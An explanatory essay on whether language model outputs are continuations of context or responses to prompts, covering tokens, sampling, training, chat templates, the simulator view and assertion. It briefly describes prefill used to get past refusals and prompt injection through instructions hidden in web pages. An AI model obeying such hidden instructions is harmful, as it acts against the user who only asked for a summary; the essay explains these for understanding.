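# Whether language model outputs are responses to prompts or continuations of context

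## How a language model turns a prompt into an output

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. When someone types a question and gets text back, most people would say that the model has replied. Many researchers say instead that it has continued a document that contained a question. Models now also run commands, edit files and send messages, and people tend to describe this as acting. These descriptions lead to different expectations. For example, a model that continues documents might give a careless answer to a question full of spelling mistakes, because carelessly written documents tend to be careless throughout, while a model that responds to requests should disregard the mistakes.

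### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model works on tokens, short strings that are often a word or part of a word. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI (2025) uses the question "What is 2 + 2?" as an example in its guide to gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. The answer, "2 + 2 = 4.", is eight tokens long. The digit 2 is number 17, the full stop is number 13, and some of the spaces are separate tokens.

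A language model is built around a neural network. Schlangen (2024), in *LLMs as Function Approximators*, defines this network as a function from a sequence of tokens to a distribution over the vocabulary, which gives the probability of each token coming next. The input tokens at each step are the context. The prompt is the part of the context that comes from outside the model, usually from a user or a developer, and the rest is text the model has already produced.

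To get more than one token, software around the network picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end of the context and runs the network again. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the output, the probability of the whole output is

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the output tokens before position $t$. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 thus has a probability of 0.684. The formula is the chain rule of probability theory and would hold for any text from any source; the network's contribution is the individual factors. Each factor depends on the tokens before it, so one odd pick early on shifts every distribution that follows.

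Choosing the next token according to the model's probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are chosen. At temperature $T$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 stay the same at a temperature of 1 but become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5. At temperature 0, or "greedy decoding", the software always chooses the most probable token.

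Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. The three tokens above have an entropy of 0.90 nats at temperature 1 and 0.59 at temperature 0.5. If all three were equally likely, the entropy would be 1.10. Low entropy means that the network puts most of its probability on a few tokens, which people loosely call confidence.

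Temperature can change the result of an experiment. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 models each answer a question and then write the user's next message. A second model judged whether that message reacted to the answer as a real user's might. For Qwen3.5-27B on school mathematics problems, the share of genuine follow-ups was 0% under greedy decoding and 22% at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, the same model might repeat the original question word for word. An experiment on a model's most probable text may miss the range of text it can plausibly produce, and vice versa.

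The vocabulary includes a special token for the end of a turn, and the software stops generating when that token is sampled. The network therefore predicts the end of a turn the same way it predicts any other token, by assigning it a probability at each step. Software can also cut the text off at a length limit, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reports to developers which of the two happened.

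### How developers train the network

A network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pre-training, developers run it over an enormous body of text. At each position they compute a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that comes next in the text. Then they adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss. A network with only this training is called a base model.

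This kind of prediction requires more than knowledge of word order. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a page that reads "What is 347 × 28?" and then begins a worked solution. To predict the rest well, a network needs some way of doing the multiplication. They also point out that a base model can already serve as a crude assistant. One early method put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question and had the model continue the text.

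Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn a base model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes the stages in order, starting with instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, developers collect conversations that contain good answers and train the network on them with the same next-token loss as before. In preference training, people or another model compare two answers to the same prompt, and training shifts probability towards the preferred one, either directly or through a reward model, a separate network that learns to score answers as the judges would.

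Reinforcement learning trains the network on text it generates itself, called on-policy text, whereas pre-training and supervised fine-tuning train it to match existing text. A reward model scores each attempt, or a program scores it by checking a mathematical result or running tests on code. There is no example answer to match, so training uses the scores to make the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable.

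Supervised fine-tuning has one technical detail that matters a good deal for the question of continuing versus responding. Developers usually compute the loss on the assistant's turns only. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning, gives the standard form:

$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, and the mask $m_j$ is 1 for tokens in the assistant's turns and 0 for all others. The user's words stay in the context and influence every later prediction, but errors in predicting them don't add to the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for this: the model should learn to produce the answer, and including the prompt in the loss wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

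*Pearl-Chat* (2026) describes training a small model for Luganda, a language of Uganda, for 3,000 steps with loss on every token, then for 1,000 steps on conversations with loss only on the assistant's words and the end-of-text marker. Because the loss includes the marker, the network learns when to stop as well as what to write.

Masking is a convention, and researchers have tried alternatives. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes training on the user's instructions too and leaving out only the formatting markers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) replaces the on-off mask with two adjustable weights, one for prompt tokens and one for answer tokens, which standard practice sets to 0 and 1. It argues that a network with no training signal from prompts may struggle with unfamiliar ones. In one controlled comparison, *Improving Multilingual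 Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports an average score of 38.7 with masking and 39.4 without. This small gap comes from a single pair of runs, so it shows little more than that masking does not always help.

A mask also does not confine the effects of training to the assistant's turns, because the same weights produce the user's turns. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave a small Qwen model extra training for collaborative conversation, aimed only at the assistant's turns, and the model then produced genuine follow-ups more often in the user's turns.

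### A chat as the network receives it

A chat window shows messages in separate boxes. The network gets one sequence. Software flattens the conversation with a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where each message starts and ends and whether it belongs to the system, the user or the assistant. (System messages carry background instructions, usually from the developer.) With plain words in brackets standing in for the special tokens, the gpt-oss example looks like this:

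> (message opens) user (text begins) What is 2 + 2? (message closes) (message opens) assistant

The string ends after the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. In OpenAI's example, it produces 36 more tokens. Eighteen are a note in a reasoning channel that this is simple arithmetic, eight are the answer the user sees, and the other ten are markers and labels.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models, writes in its guide *Chat templates*, "All causal LMs, whether chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens." ("Causal" means that each prediction uses only the tokens before it.) The markers work because the model was trained with them. Two chat models built on the same Mistral base use different markers, and either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the software leaves off the final marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue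 the user's message instead of answering it.

This layout makes possible a technique called prefill. Someone other than the model writes the first words of the assistant's turn, and the model has to carry on from them:

> (message opens) user (text begins) What is 2 + 2? (message closes) (message opens) assistant (channel) final (text begins) The sum of two and two is

Nothing in the string shows who wrote the last seven words, which sit where the model's own words would. In an example from Anthropic, the developer supplies "Hello, my name is" and the model's text begins with "Claude". Developers used prefill to force an answer into a fixed format such as JSON, to skip polite openings and to get past needless refusals, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Anthropic no longer allows prefill at the end of a conversation for Claude 4.6 and later models, and such requests return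 an error. Anyone who runs an open model can still use it, and Hugging Face provides a setting for it.

### The network, the system and the character

People use "the model" to mean at least three things. One is the network, a function that maps tokens to probabilities. Another is the deployed system, which also includes the chat template, the sampling software, the developer's instructions and any tools. A third is the character whose lines appear in the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues call this character "the Assistant" and the deployed systems "AI assistants". People disagree about whether the output is best understood as the character's speech.

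In everyday talk, "the model" can mean the network, the character or the system. "The model gave the digit 4 a probability of 0.98" is about the network, and "The model apologised" is about the character. "The model forgot what it was thinking" may well be about the system, because the system controls what goes into the context. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss to delete the reasoning from earlier turns once the model has given its final answer. If the user then asks about that reasoning, the network has to produce an answer without it.

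A system built on a language model can look up the weather even though the network itself produces only tokens. Asked about the weather in San Francisco, gpt-oss generates text that names a weather function and the city, followed by a special token that halts generation. Software outside the network runs the function and adds the result (sunny, 20 degrees) to the same string as a further message. The network then continues generating from the longer string.

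The assistant character is also distinct from the network, which can generate the user's messages too. Shekkizhar and colleagues got the user's next message by ending the string with the marker for a user turn and running the same weights.

### From "completions" to "responses"

The names developers give their interfaces have shifted from completions toward messages and responses. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*, a post from July 2023, dates the company's Completions API, the interface through which other programs used its models, to June 2020. A developer sent a freeform string and got back text that followed it. Chat Completions, which takes a list of messages with roles, arrived in March 2023 and by July accounted for 97% of the use of GPT models through the API. OpenAI then labelled the older interface "legacy". The Responses API followed in March 2025, according to OpenAI's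 *Deprecations*. OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API* recommends it for all new projects, though the company still supports Chat Completions. The guide describes the items a model can return as a range of "model actions". Anthropic made a similar change, from Text Completions to Messages.

The names of OpenAI's interfaces are weak evidence about what the networks do. OpenAI gave practical reasons for the move to chat: better results from structured prompts and some protection against users inserting their own instructions. Developers could simulate a chat in the old interface by formatting the prompt string, according to the company's guide. A developer who uses Responses can send just the newest question with a reference to the previous response, but OpenAI still charges for every earlier token in the chain as input.

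The same string of tokens can be described as a continuation, a response or an action. It is a continuation if it would be likely to come next in documents like the one the model was given. It is a response if the model treats part of the context as addressed to it and does what that part calls for. It is an action if the output is selected for its consequences and the model treats that output as its own doing rather than as evidence about the world.

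## What it means to continue a context

Every output of a language model continues its context in a formal sense, because the model adds each new token to the end of the string. A poem, a refusal and a page of gibberish are all continuations in this sense. Because the formal sense covers every possible output, no experiment could show that an output isn't a continuation, and calling it one doesn't help predict what it will be.

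The predictive sense is stronger. An output is a continuation in this sense if it is drawn from the model's estimate of how the context would continue in some body of documents, such as the web pages a developer collected for pre-training. This description can be false because it implies, for example, that a list should go on as a list and that a question should get an answer only if documents of that sort usually supply one.

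### How the predictive sense can fail

Suppose a developer trains a network to produce the word "banana" after every context. Its outputs are continuations in the formal sense, but not continuations of web pages in the predictive sense, because they do not depend on how web pages continue.

Pre-training pushes a network the other way. Suppose that in the training text another question follows a bare question 70% of the time and an answer follows it 30% of the time. If the network gives another question the probability $q$, its average loss is

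$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when $q$ is 0.7. A network that put 0.99 on the more common case would have an average loss of 1.39. Training therefore rewards probabilities that match the frequencies in the text, and sampling from those probabilities produces another question about 70% of the time.

That last step assumes a temperature of 1. Under greedy decoding, the same network would produce another question every time, although the documents do not always continue that way. Strictly speaking, even a base model's output is a continuation in the predictive sense only when the software samples from the model's unmodified probabilities.

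The claim that a model is continuing "some body of documents" can be proved wrong only if one names the documents before looking at the output. Any pattern of output matches some imaginable collection of texts, if only the collection of everything the model would ever write. Someone who says that a chatbot is continuing "a transcript of a chatbot like this one" has chosen documents that fit whatever the chatbot does, which makes the predictive sense as empty as the formal one.

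A model can be wrong about documents and still be continuing them, since the definition concerns the model's estimate. A poor match with real text therefore doesn't settle whether the model is continuing the context. A more informative test is to change something that indicates what kind of document the context is but not what the user wants, such as the spelling mistakes mentioned at the start, and see whether the output changes.

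### Inferring the kind of document

A prompt is usually a fragment that could come from many kinds of document, and what comes next depends on which kind it is. Let $x$ be the context, $y$ the text that follows and $z$ the kind of document. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

The probability of $y$ given the context is the sum of its probabilities in each kind of document, weighted by how probable that kind is given the context. The kind of document, $z$, is latent, meaning that it does not appear in the text and a reader has to infer it.

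Here is an example with invented numbers. The context is a bare question, "What is the capital of Peru?", and there are only two kinds of document. The probability is 0.7 that the question comes from a list of questions, such as a quiz sheet, and 0.3 that it comes from a question-and-answer page. Suppose that the next line is another question with probability 0.95 in a list and 0.10 on a question-and-answer page. The overall probability of another question is

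$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.695$$

So a network that has the answer stored in its weights will still write another question more than two times out of three.

Now add "A:" on the next line. Suppose that this has a probability of 0.02 in a list of questions and 0.8 on a question-and-answer page. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a question-and-answer page rises from 0.3 to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.24}{0.254} \approx 0.94$$

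Suppose also that an answer follows "A:" with probability 0.95 on a question-and-answer page and 0.4 in a list of questions, where "A:" may instead label the first option of a multiple-choice item. The overall probability of an answer is then about 0.92. Adding these two characters changes the most likely output from a question to an answer, even though they contain no request and no information about Peru.

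The same calculation is simpler with odds. The odds of a question-and-answer page start at 3 to 7. The label "A:" is 40 times as probable on such a page as in a list, so it multiplies the odds by 40, to about 17 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount, which makes the idea easier to test on real models.

The formula is an identity of probability theory. It holds for any distribution over documents and any way of sorting them into kinds, so it does not imply that a network contains a list of document types or computes the sum. It becomes a claim about a network only when someone specifies the kinds and their probabilities and compares the result with what the network does. The variable $z$ can also be something other than a type of document. *Stories in Space* (2026) proposes treating story understanding, and learning from context more generally, as a path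 through a space of beliefs about concepts, with the beliefs changing as the story unfolds.

### GPT-3 and the moon landing

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, published in January 2022, illustrates the predictive sense of continuing a context. It compares two models' outputs for the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, a base model from 2020, wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with post-training, wrote a sentence about people going to the moon and taking pictures.

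GPT-3's output is useless as a response but quite good as a guess at the rest of a document, because a line that asks for an explanation suited to a six-year-old, with nothing before it, could easily be the first item in a set of exercises. OpenAI attributed such failures in part to training on internet text, which taught GPT-3 to predict the next word rather than do what the user wanted. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at the company, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was trying to guess a pattern, as if the prompt were "text on a random webpage".

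OpenAI chose this one output to show off its newer model and did not report how often GPT-3 behaved this way. The same page also describes a broader test, in which OpenAI gave GPT-3 extra text before the request, meant to put it into an "instruction-following mode". In terms of the formula, the extra text raises the probability of documents in which someone carries out instructions. Raters still preferred InstructGPT's outputs, so the contexts OpenAI tried did not do everything that post-training did.

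### Does the formula describe real models?

Researchers first used the formula to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its context with no change to its weights. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Nobody had trained it to learn from examples, and web pages rarely consist of unrelated sentences about famous people.

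Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that in-context learning comes from predicting long documents. A biography keeps to one subject and tends to move from name to nationality to occupation. To predict it well, a network has to infer early on what kind of text it is. The same inference works on a list of examples because they all fit one pattern. The paper's main equation is the formula above, with an integral instead of the sum and "concept" instead of the kind of document.

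A prompt made of separate examples is an improbable document. After "German", a biography is unlikely to continue with "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the network's best guess still approaches the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more information about the shared concept than the unlikely transitions between them obscure.

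"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" uses an artificial language to test the idea that a model learns from examples in a prompt by inferring what kind of document it is continuing. Each training document came from one of five concepts, which were sets of rules for moving between hidden states that emit tokens. After training on 1,000 documents, about ten million tokens in all, small networks learned from examples in a prompt, and they did better with more and longer examples. They did not learn this way when all the training documents came from a single concept, when the training data were random sequences containing every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, or when the prompt used a concept absent from training. These results fit the idea, but because the language was designed to match the theory, they show only that the mechanism can work, not that GPT-3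 uses it.

Later work applied the formula to full-size models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) mostly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. In one test, the context contained up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", answered as someone who believes that life has no meaning would answer them. The researchers then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question in the same way. The probability barely changed with the first few examples, then rose quickly and levelled off. Bayes' rule predicts this S-shaped curve if each example adds to the logarithm of the odds.

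An S-shaped curve is weak evidence by itself, since many kinds of learning produce one. Bigelow and colleagues ran a harder test using activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activity. They assumed that steering changes the starting odds of a concept while examples supply evidence for it, so the two effects add on a logarithmic scale. They fitted this model to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict results at others. Across five sets of questions, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the actual probabilities. Independent examples should each add the same amount of evidence, but to fit the data, the model had to let the total grow more slowly than the number of examples.

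Other tests have gone against the Bayesian reading. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, give the example of a drug trial with 100 patients, of whom 50 have been observed. The order of the patients carries no information. A Bayesian who knows this and predicts the result for the next patient should make the same prediction, on average, after first inventing results for some of the others, because invented results add no knowledge. In symbols, where $Z_i$ is the result for patient $i$,

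$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$$

for every $k$ above zero. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Falck and colleagues tested it on simple artificial data with Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held over short generated sequences, but over longer ones the predictions drifted. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

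This result is evidence against treating a language model as an ideal statistician. It is weaker evidence against the predictive sense of continuation, because a good model of documents could fail the same test. The order of results doesn't matter in a drug trial, but order often matters in text that people wrote. For example, people who make up a list of coin tosses tend to avoid long runs of heads, so a network that predicted such lists perfectly would violate the martingale property.

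*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), the newest check, is broader. It tested whether models' beliefs are consistent with one another and whether they reach the right answer when there is one, and found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update beliefs in context. The formula is therefore an idealisation. It predicts well which way a change of context will move the output, but to predict how far, researchers have had to fit extra parameters to each model's behaviour.

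### The simulator view

The idea that a context selects a kind of document leads to a larger claim about what a base model is. In September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, a writer known as janus argued in the essay "Simulators" that a network trained to predict text, such as GPT-3, is a simulator when it is sampled repeatedly. On this view, the network has learned rules for how text unfolds and applies them to whatever text it is given. Janus called the characters, conversations and events in the output "simulacra", the things simulated.

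Janus compared the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern everything that happens when a student sits an exam, but if the student gets a question wrong, we attribute the mistake to the student, not the laws. The same laws govern the student at the next desk, who got it right. Likewise, if GPT-3 writes a conversation in which someone makes a mistake in arithmetic, the mistake belongs to that character. A different context might produce a character who gets the sum right, so a test with one prompt can easily underestimate what a network can do.

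The essay set this view against older categories from writing about advanced AI:

- An agent chooses actions to achieve a goal. GPT-3 will write a character who pursues some goal and, just as readily, a rival who wants to prevent it. Janus also rejected the suggestion that GPT-3 is an agent whose goal is accurate prediction. Such an agent might steer a text towards something easy to predict. In pre-training, however, the network's output never becomes part of the context, so steering brings no reward.
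- An oracle aims to give true answers. Pre-training rewards probable text, and where people often repeat a false belief, the probable text is false.
- A tool does one specialised job. GPT-3 can do many jobs, but its developers did not optimise it for any of them.

Imitation learning, in which a network copies a demonstrator's behaviour, comes closer to describing language models. Janus thought this term was also misleading, because it suggests that a single person is being copied. Text on the internet has countless authors, and most useful prompts never appeared in it.

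The essay was about models with no post-training, so its arguments apply less directly to assistants, which developers train to give correct answers and complete tasks. An assistant may still continue a document when the context lacks the usual chat markers.

Readers disagreed about how much the essay added. Beth Barnes, in *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, doubted that it improved much on saying that the model predicts which token would come next in its training data. She thought it more useful to ask exactly what was in that data. One respondent defended the essay as a correction to two worse ideas, that GPT-3 is a traditional rational agent and that it is "just" a stochastic parrot, repeating patterns without understanding them. Against the second idea, the respondent argued that a network might need a complicated model of the world to predict text well.

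### Objections to the simulator view

Some critics object that a network predicts over many possible sources rather than simulating any one of them. A prompt that reads like the first line of a satirical news story may make the publication clear, but not the writer, the date or the planned ending. The network's probabilities for the next token average over these possibilities, as in the formula. Saying that the model "is simulating a satirist" describes only one term of that sum.

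Defenders of the simulator view mostly accept this objection, but reply that the view was always about a range of possible worlds that narrows as the text grows. On that reading the objection is about wording, though the wording can mislead. Someone who pictures a single simulated author might expect ten samples from one short prompt to share an outlook. But if the network gives a quiz sheet a probability of 0.7 and a question-and-answer page 0.3, about three of the ten samples should read like a question-and-answer page.

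Barnes objects that it is unclear what would count as a correct simulation, because no fact settles how a prompt "really" continues if it never occurred in the training data. The closest substitute is whatever would have followed the prompt if it had been in the data, and that may have little to do with the outside world. Barnes gives the example of asking a model for the result of a very expensive experiment that nobody has run. A document reporting such a result would probably contain invented numbers, so even a perfect predictor might invent them. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn about the world from a simulator, but not for the predictive sense of continuation, which concerns only documents.

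Barnes also describes a prompt that introduces a blog post, gives only its title and then asks what the post says about the history of the field. The model answered as if it had the whole post. Barnes suggests that this happens partly because documents in the training data had lost text, such as passages inside images, so it was quite ordinary for a document to discuss a missing passage. According to Barnes, some people who favoured the simulator view had concluded that no training could teach a model to tell whether a passage was present or missing, since it simulates someone reading a page either way. Barnes disagreed, arguing that a network that copies a quotation from its context works quite differently inside from one that makes a quotation up, and that it would be surprising if nobody could detect the difference.

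Another difficulty is that long outputs drift away from real text. In pre-training, the network predicts each token from text that someone else wrote, but when it generates, it has to build on its own output, including its errors. Suppose that at every step a network puts 1% of its probability on tokens that would never occur at that point in a real document. This adds only about 0.01 nats of loss per token, so the network still counts as an excellent predictor. But about 63% of its outputs will contain at least one impossible token after 100 steps, and more than 99.99% will after 1,000. After the first such token, the context is unlike anything in training, and low loss on real documents no longer guarantees sensible behaviour.

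One reply was that janus's long simulations involved a person who chose between branches and edited the text. That explains how the long texts stayed coherent, but the point about unaided generation still stands. A short output from a good base model is probably close to how a document would continue. Over thousands of tokens, this needs to be checked for each model. Barnes adds that later models may recognize that the text is a model's output, which would change their predictions again.

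Stuart Armstrong raised an objection in a February 2023 post, *You're not a simulation, 'cause you're hallucinating*. Armstrong asked ChatGPT for reviews of nonexistent films in the voices of famously truthful characters, such as Spock from *Star Trek* reviewing "The giant that came to tea". Armstrong argued that a simulation of a truthful person should say that it hasn't heard of the film, but ChatGPT wrote the reviews. Armstrong's explanation was that people seldom ask about films that don't exist, and people who haven't seen a film seldom post to say so. Text that follows a question about a film is therefore nearly always by someone with an opinion on it.

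Several readers answered that the simulator view can account for this. ChatGPT may have been simulating a skewed sample of people, those who do have answers, or it may have been simulating Spock in a world where the film exists. Spock is already fictional, so a world that also includes an invented film is no less legitimate. The latent-context formula gives much the same result, because a request for a review is strong evidence that the film exists.

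These replies save the simulator view, but if one can always pick the simulated world after seeing the output, then no output could count against the view, just as no output could count against a claim about "some body of documents". The person who suggested the world with the extra film conceded that the view may mislead in practice even if it can be rescued. Armstrong's explanation is better because it starts from a fact about the training data that anyone could check. The example is also weaker evidence about base models than it looks, because ChatGPT had been through post-training and a person asked to write Spock's review would probably just write one.

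### "It only predicts the next token"

People often use the way language models work to dismiss the idea that they do anything but continue text. The argument has two premises:

1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. Something that only predicts the next token only continues text.

One seemingly valid argument that a language model only continues text starts from the premise that the model predicts the next token. "Predicts the next token" can describe the format of the output, the training objective or the computation that training produced. The premise is plainly true of the format, but it must be true of the computation for the argument to reach an interesting conclusion.

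A language model generates text one token at a time, each added to the context before it. This format makes the output a continuation in the formal sense, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't settle whether the output is also a response. A person at a keyboard types one character at a time whether they are answering a letter or copying one out.

Developers train base models to predict the next token of existing text. This is a good reason to expect a base model's output to be a continuation in the predictive sense, and GPT-3's list of requests supports that expectation. It is not proof, as the trouble with long outputs shows, and it does not carry over to assistants, because reinforcement learning has no existing text to match. After reinforcement learning, the network still outputs numbers that add up to one, but a high number may mean that a token tends to appear in successful attempts,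 rather than that it would be common in any set of documents. In that case, "predicts" only loosely describes what the network does.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because developers pre-train language models to minimise errors in predicting tokens, the models only predict tokens and so cannot do anything as sophisticated as reasoning. Millière and Buckner point out that this inference ignores post-training. It also confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of the system.

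In one version of the artificial-language experiment by Xie and colleagues, two transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, both had a loss of 1.33 on new documents. An LSTM, an older type of network, did slightly worse, at 1.35. But when each had to learn from 64 examples in a prompt, the LSTM was right 96% of the time and the transformers 81% and 85%. Networks that predict documents almost equally well can thus behave quite differently on contexts unlike those documents. This is because the training objective doesn't determine how a network makes its predictions, and different methods can lead to different outputs on such contexts.

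Millière and Buckner describe a study of Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could work out the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to flip a piece, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The network had learned to track a board that was never in its training data, because doing so helped it predict the next move. Later work suggests that it relies on a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single procedure. It is more controversial whether models trained on ordinary text represent the real world in a similar way.

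Even the phrase "the next token" is too narrow for the computation. Barnes notes that training also adjusts what a network computes at early positions so as to improve predictions at later ones. A reply to Barnes gives an example. Some parts of a network record, at each position, which token came just before. This is of little use for predicting the next token there. But it allows another part, further on in the text, to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. The output at each position is still a prediction of one token, while some of the work done there serves tokens much further on. (Whether networks also plan what they will write is a separate question.)

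A sceptic can fall back on the more careful claim that language models may do well only on problems that resemble their training data, and break down when someone slightly changes a familiar puzzle. Millière and Buckner take this claim seriously and cite evidence for and against it. But it is about how well the computation generalises, and it could be true or false whether the system continues documents or responds to requests.

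Evidence that a network does more than shallow pattern matching defeats the argument from next-token prediction, but it does not show that the network is responding to anyone. A base model that multiplies 347 by 28 to predict the next line of a worked solution has done real arithmetic, and its output is still a continuation in the predictive sense. GPT-3 may well have been able to explain the moon landing even though it continued a request for an explanation with a list of further requests.

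## What it means to respond to a prompt

People use the word "response" in at least three senses. When asked for an explanation, InstructGPT wrote a sentence about people going to the moon, which looks like a response, while GPT-3 wrote a list of further requests, which does not. But in one of these senses, GPT-3 responded too.

### Three senses of "response"

In the causal sense, a response is an effect of a stimulus, as when a pupil shrinks in bright light. GPT-3's list was a response in this sense, because a different prompt would have led to different text. The same is true of almost everything a language model writes, so the causal sense is about as uninformative as the formal sense of continuation.

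The conversational sense comes from sociology. In 1973 Emanuel Schegloff and Harvey Sacks, who studied recordings of ordinary talk, described "adjacency pairs", in which one speaker's utterance calls for a matching type of utterance from another. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal. The first part makes the second relevant, so people interpret whatever comes next in light of the first and notice if nothing suitable comes. For example, a colleague's silence is a failure to answer only if someone has asked a question.

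A refusal answers a request just as an acceptance does, so a chatbot that declines to help has still responded in the conversational sense. The answer can also come later. "Can I book a table for tonight?" may get the reply "For how many?", which postpones the answer but leaves the question open. A chatbot's clarifying question does the same.

The speech-act sense is more demanding. A speech act is something a person does by saying something, such as asserting, promising or apologising. A response in this sense is an answer that other people can hold the speaker to. If a pharmacist tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, the customer can ask for reasons, expect a correction if the pharmacist finds a mistake, and blame the pharmacist for any harm.

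### An echo, a search engine, a novelist and a base model

A single exchange is not enough to show that something responds in the conversational sense. If someone shouts "Hello!" across a valley, the echo happens to be a suitable reply, but if they shout "What time is it?", the echo is an effect of the shout and not an answer. To respond, something must also change its output when what was said calls for a different reply, whereas an echo repeats the sounds regardless of their meaning.

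A search engine passes this test in a limited way. A search for the capital of Peru brings up pages about Lima, and a search for train times brings up timetables, without the engine needing to understand either query. It doesn't respond in the speech-act sense, though. A user who finds a wrong answer can complain to the company or the page's author, but it would be odd to treat the engine as having committed itself to the answer.

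A novelist may write a scene in which a detective asks "Did you take the money?" and a suspect says "No." Within the story, the suspect has answered the question and made an assertion, and may have lied. But nobody asked the novelist about the money, and readers who later learn that the suspect took it can't accuse the novelist of lying. The novelist wrote both the question and the answer without responding to anyone. A network that writes a character's lines might be in a similar position, depending on whose speech the output is.

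The most difficult case is a base model that gives the right answer. After "What is the capital of Peru?" and "A:", it may well write "Lima", which reads as a perfect second part. But in the example with invented numbers, the same network usually wrote another question when the "A:" was missing, even though the question called for an answer just as much. Its output depended on the kind of document it was continuing, so "Lima" was a continuation that had the form of an answer.

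"Response" is an alternative to "continuation" only in the conversational sense, and only if the producer takes part of the context as addressed to it. This condition can describe what the output depends on, without implying an inner experience. Given the prompt "Translate into French: What is the capital of Peru?", a model that outputs "Quelle est la capitale du Pérou ?" takes the instruction as addressed to it and the question as text to translate, while a model that outputs "Lima" takes the question as addressed to it.

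Researchers can test whether a model responds to a prompt without deciding whether it has a mind. They can move a question into a quotation, an email to summarise or a different speaker's turn, and see whether the output changes as it should. Attackers already exploit failures of this kind by hiding instructions in web pages. A model that follows such an instruction treats the text as addressed to it, when the user only wanted a summary of the page.

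### Can a language model assert anything?

The philosophical dispute is mostly about the speech-act sense, particularly assertion, the act of stating that something is so. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that an output is an assertion only if it has a descriptive function and the people or systems that deal with its producer can sanction that producer.

A thing's function, in this sense, is roughly the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping. An output has a descriptive function if its function is to be true or informative. Pre-training rewards a network for predicting false sentences as much as true ones if both occur in the text. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that base models fail the first requirement, which is that their outputs have a descriptive function. Even when an output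 of such a model is true, its function may be only to be probable.

Fine-tuning can change the function. If developers train a model for correctness, or for "groundedness", which means roughly that reliable sources support what it writes, then it produces its outputs partly because similar ones were accurate. Butlin and Viebahn accept that such models may meet the first requirement. The case is stronger for reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program rewards only correct answers. It is less clear for preference training, which rewards what looks right to the judges.

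Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) take a more favorable view of base models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, arguing that in limited domains pre-training alone may select for internal states whose function involves the world. The Othello network, which tracked the board without receiving it as input, suggests how this might work. But an internal state and an output can have different functions. For example, a network might track the facts in order to predict what a misinformed writer will say, and it could then predict correctly by producing a false sentence.

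Butlin and Viebahn think that fine-tuned models still fail the second requirement. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, break their account of sanction into three conditions:

- Others keep track of the producer's credibility.
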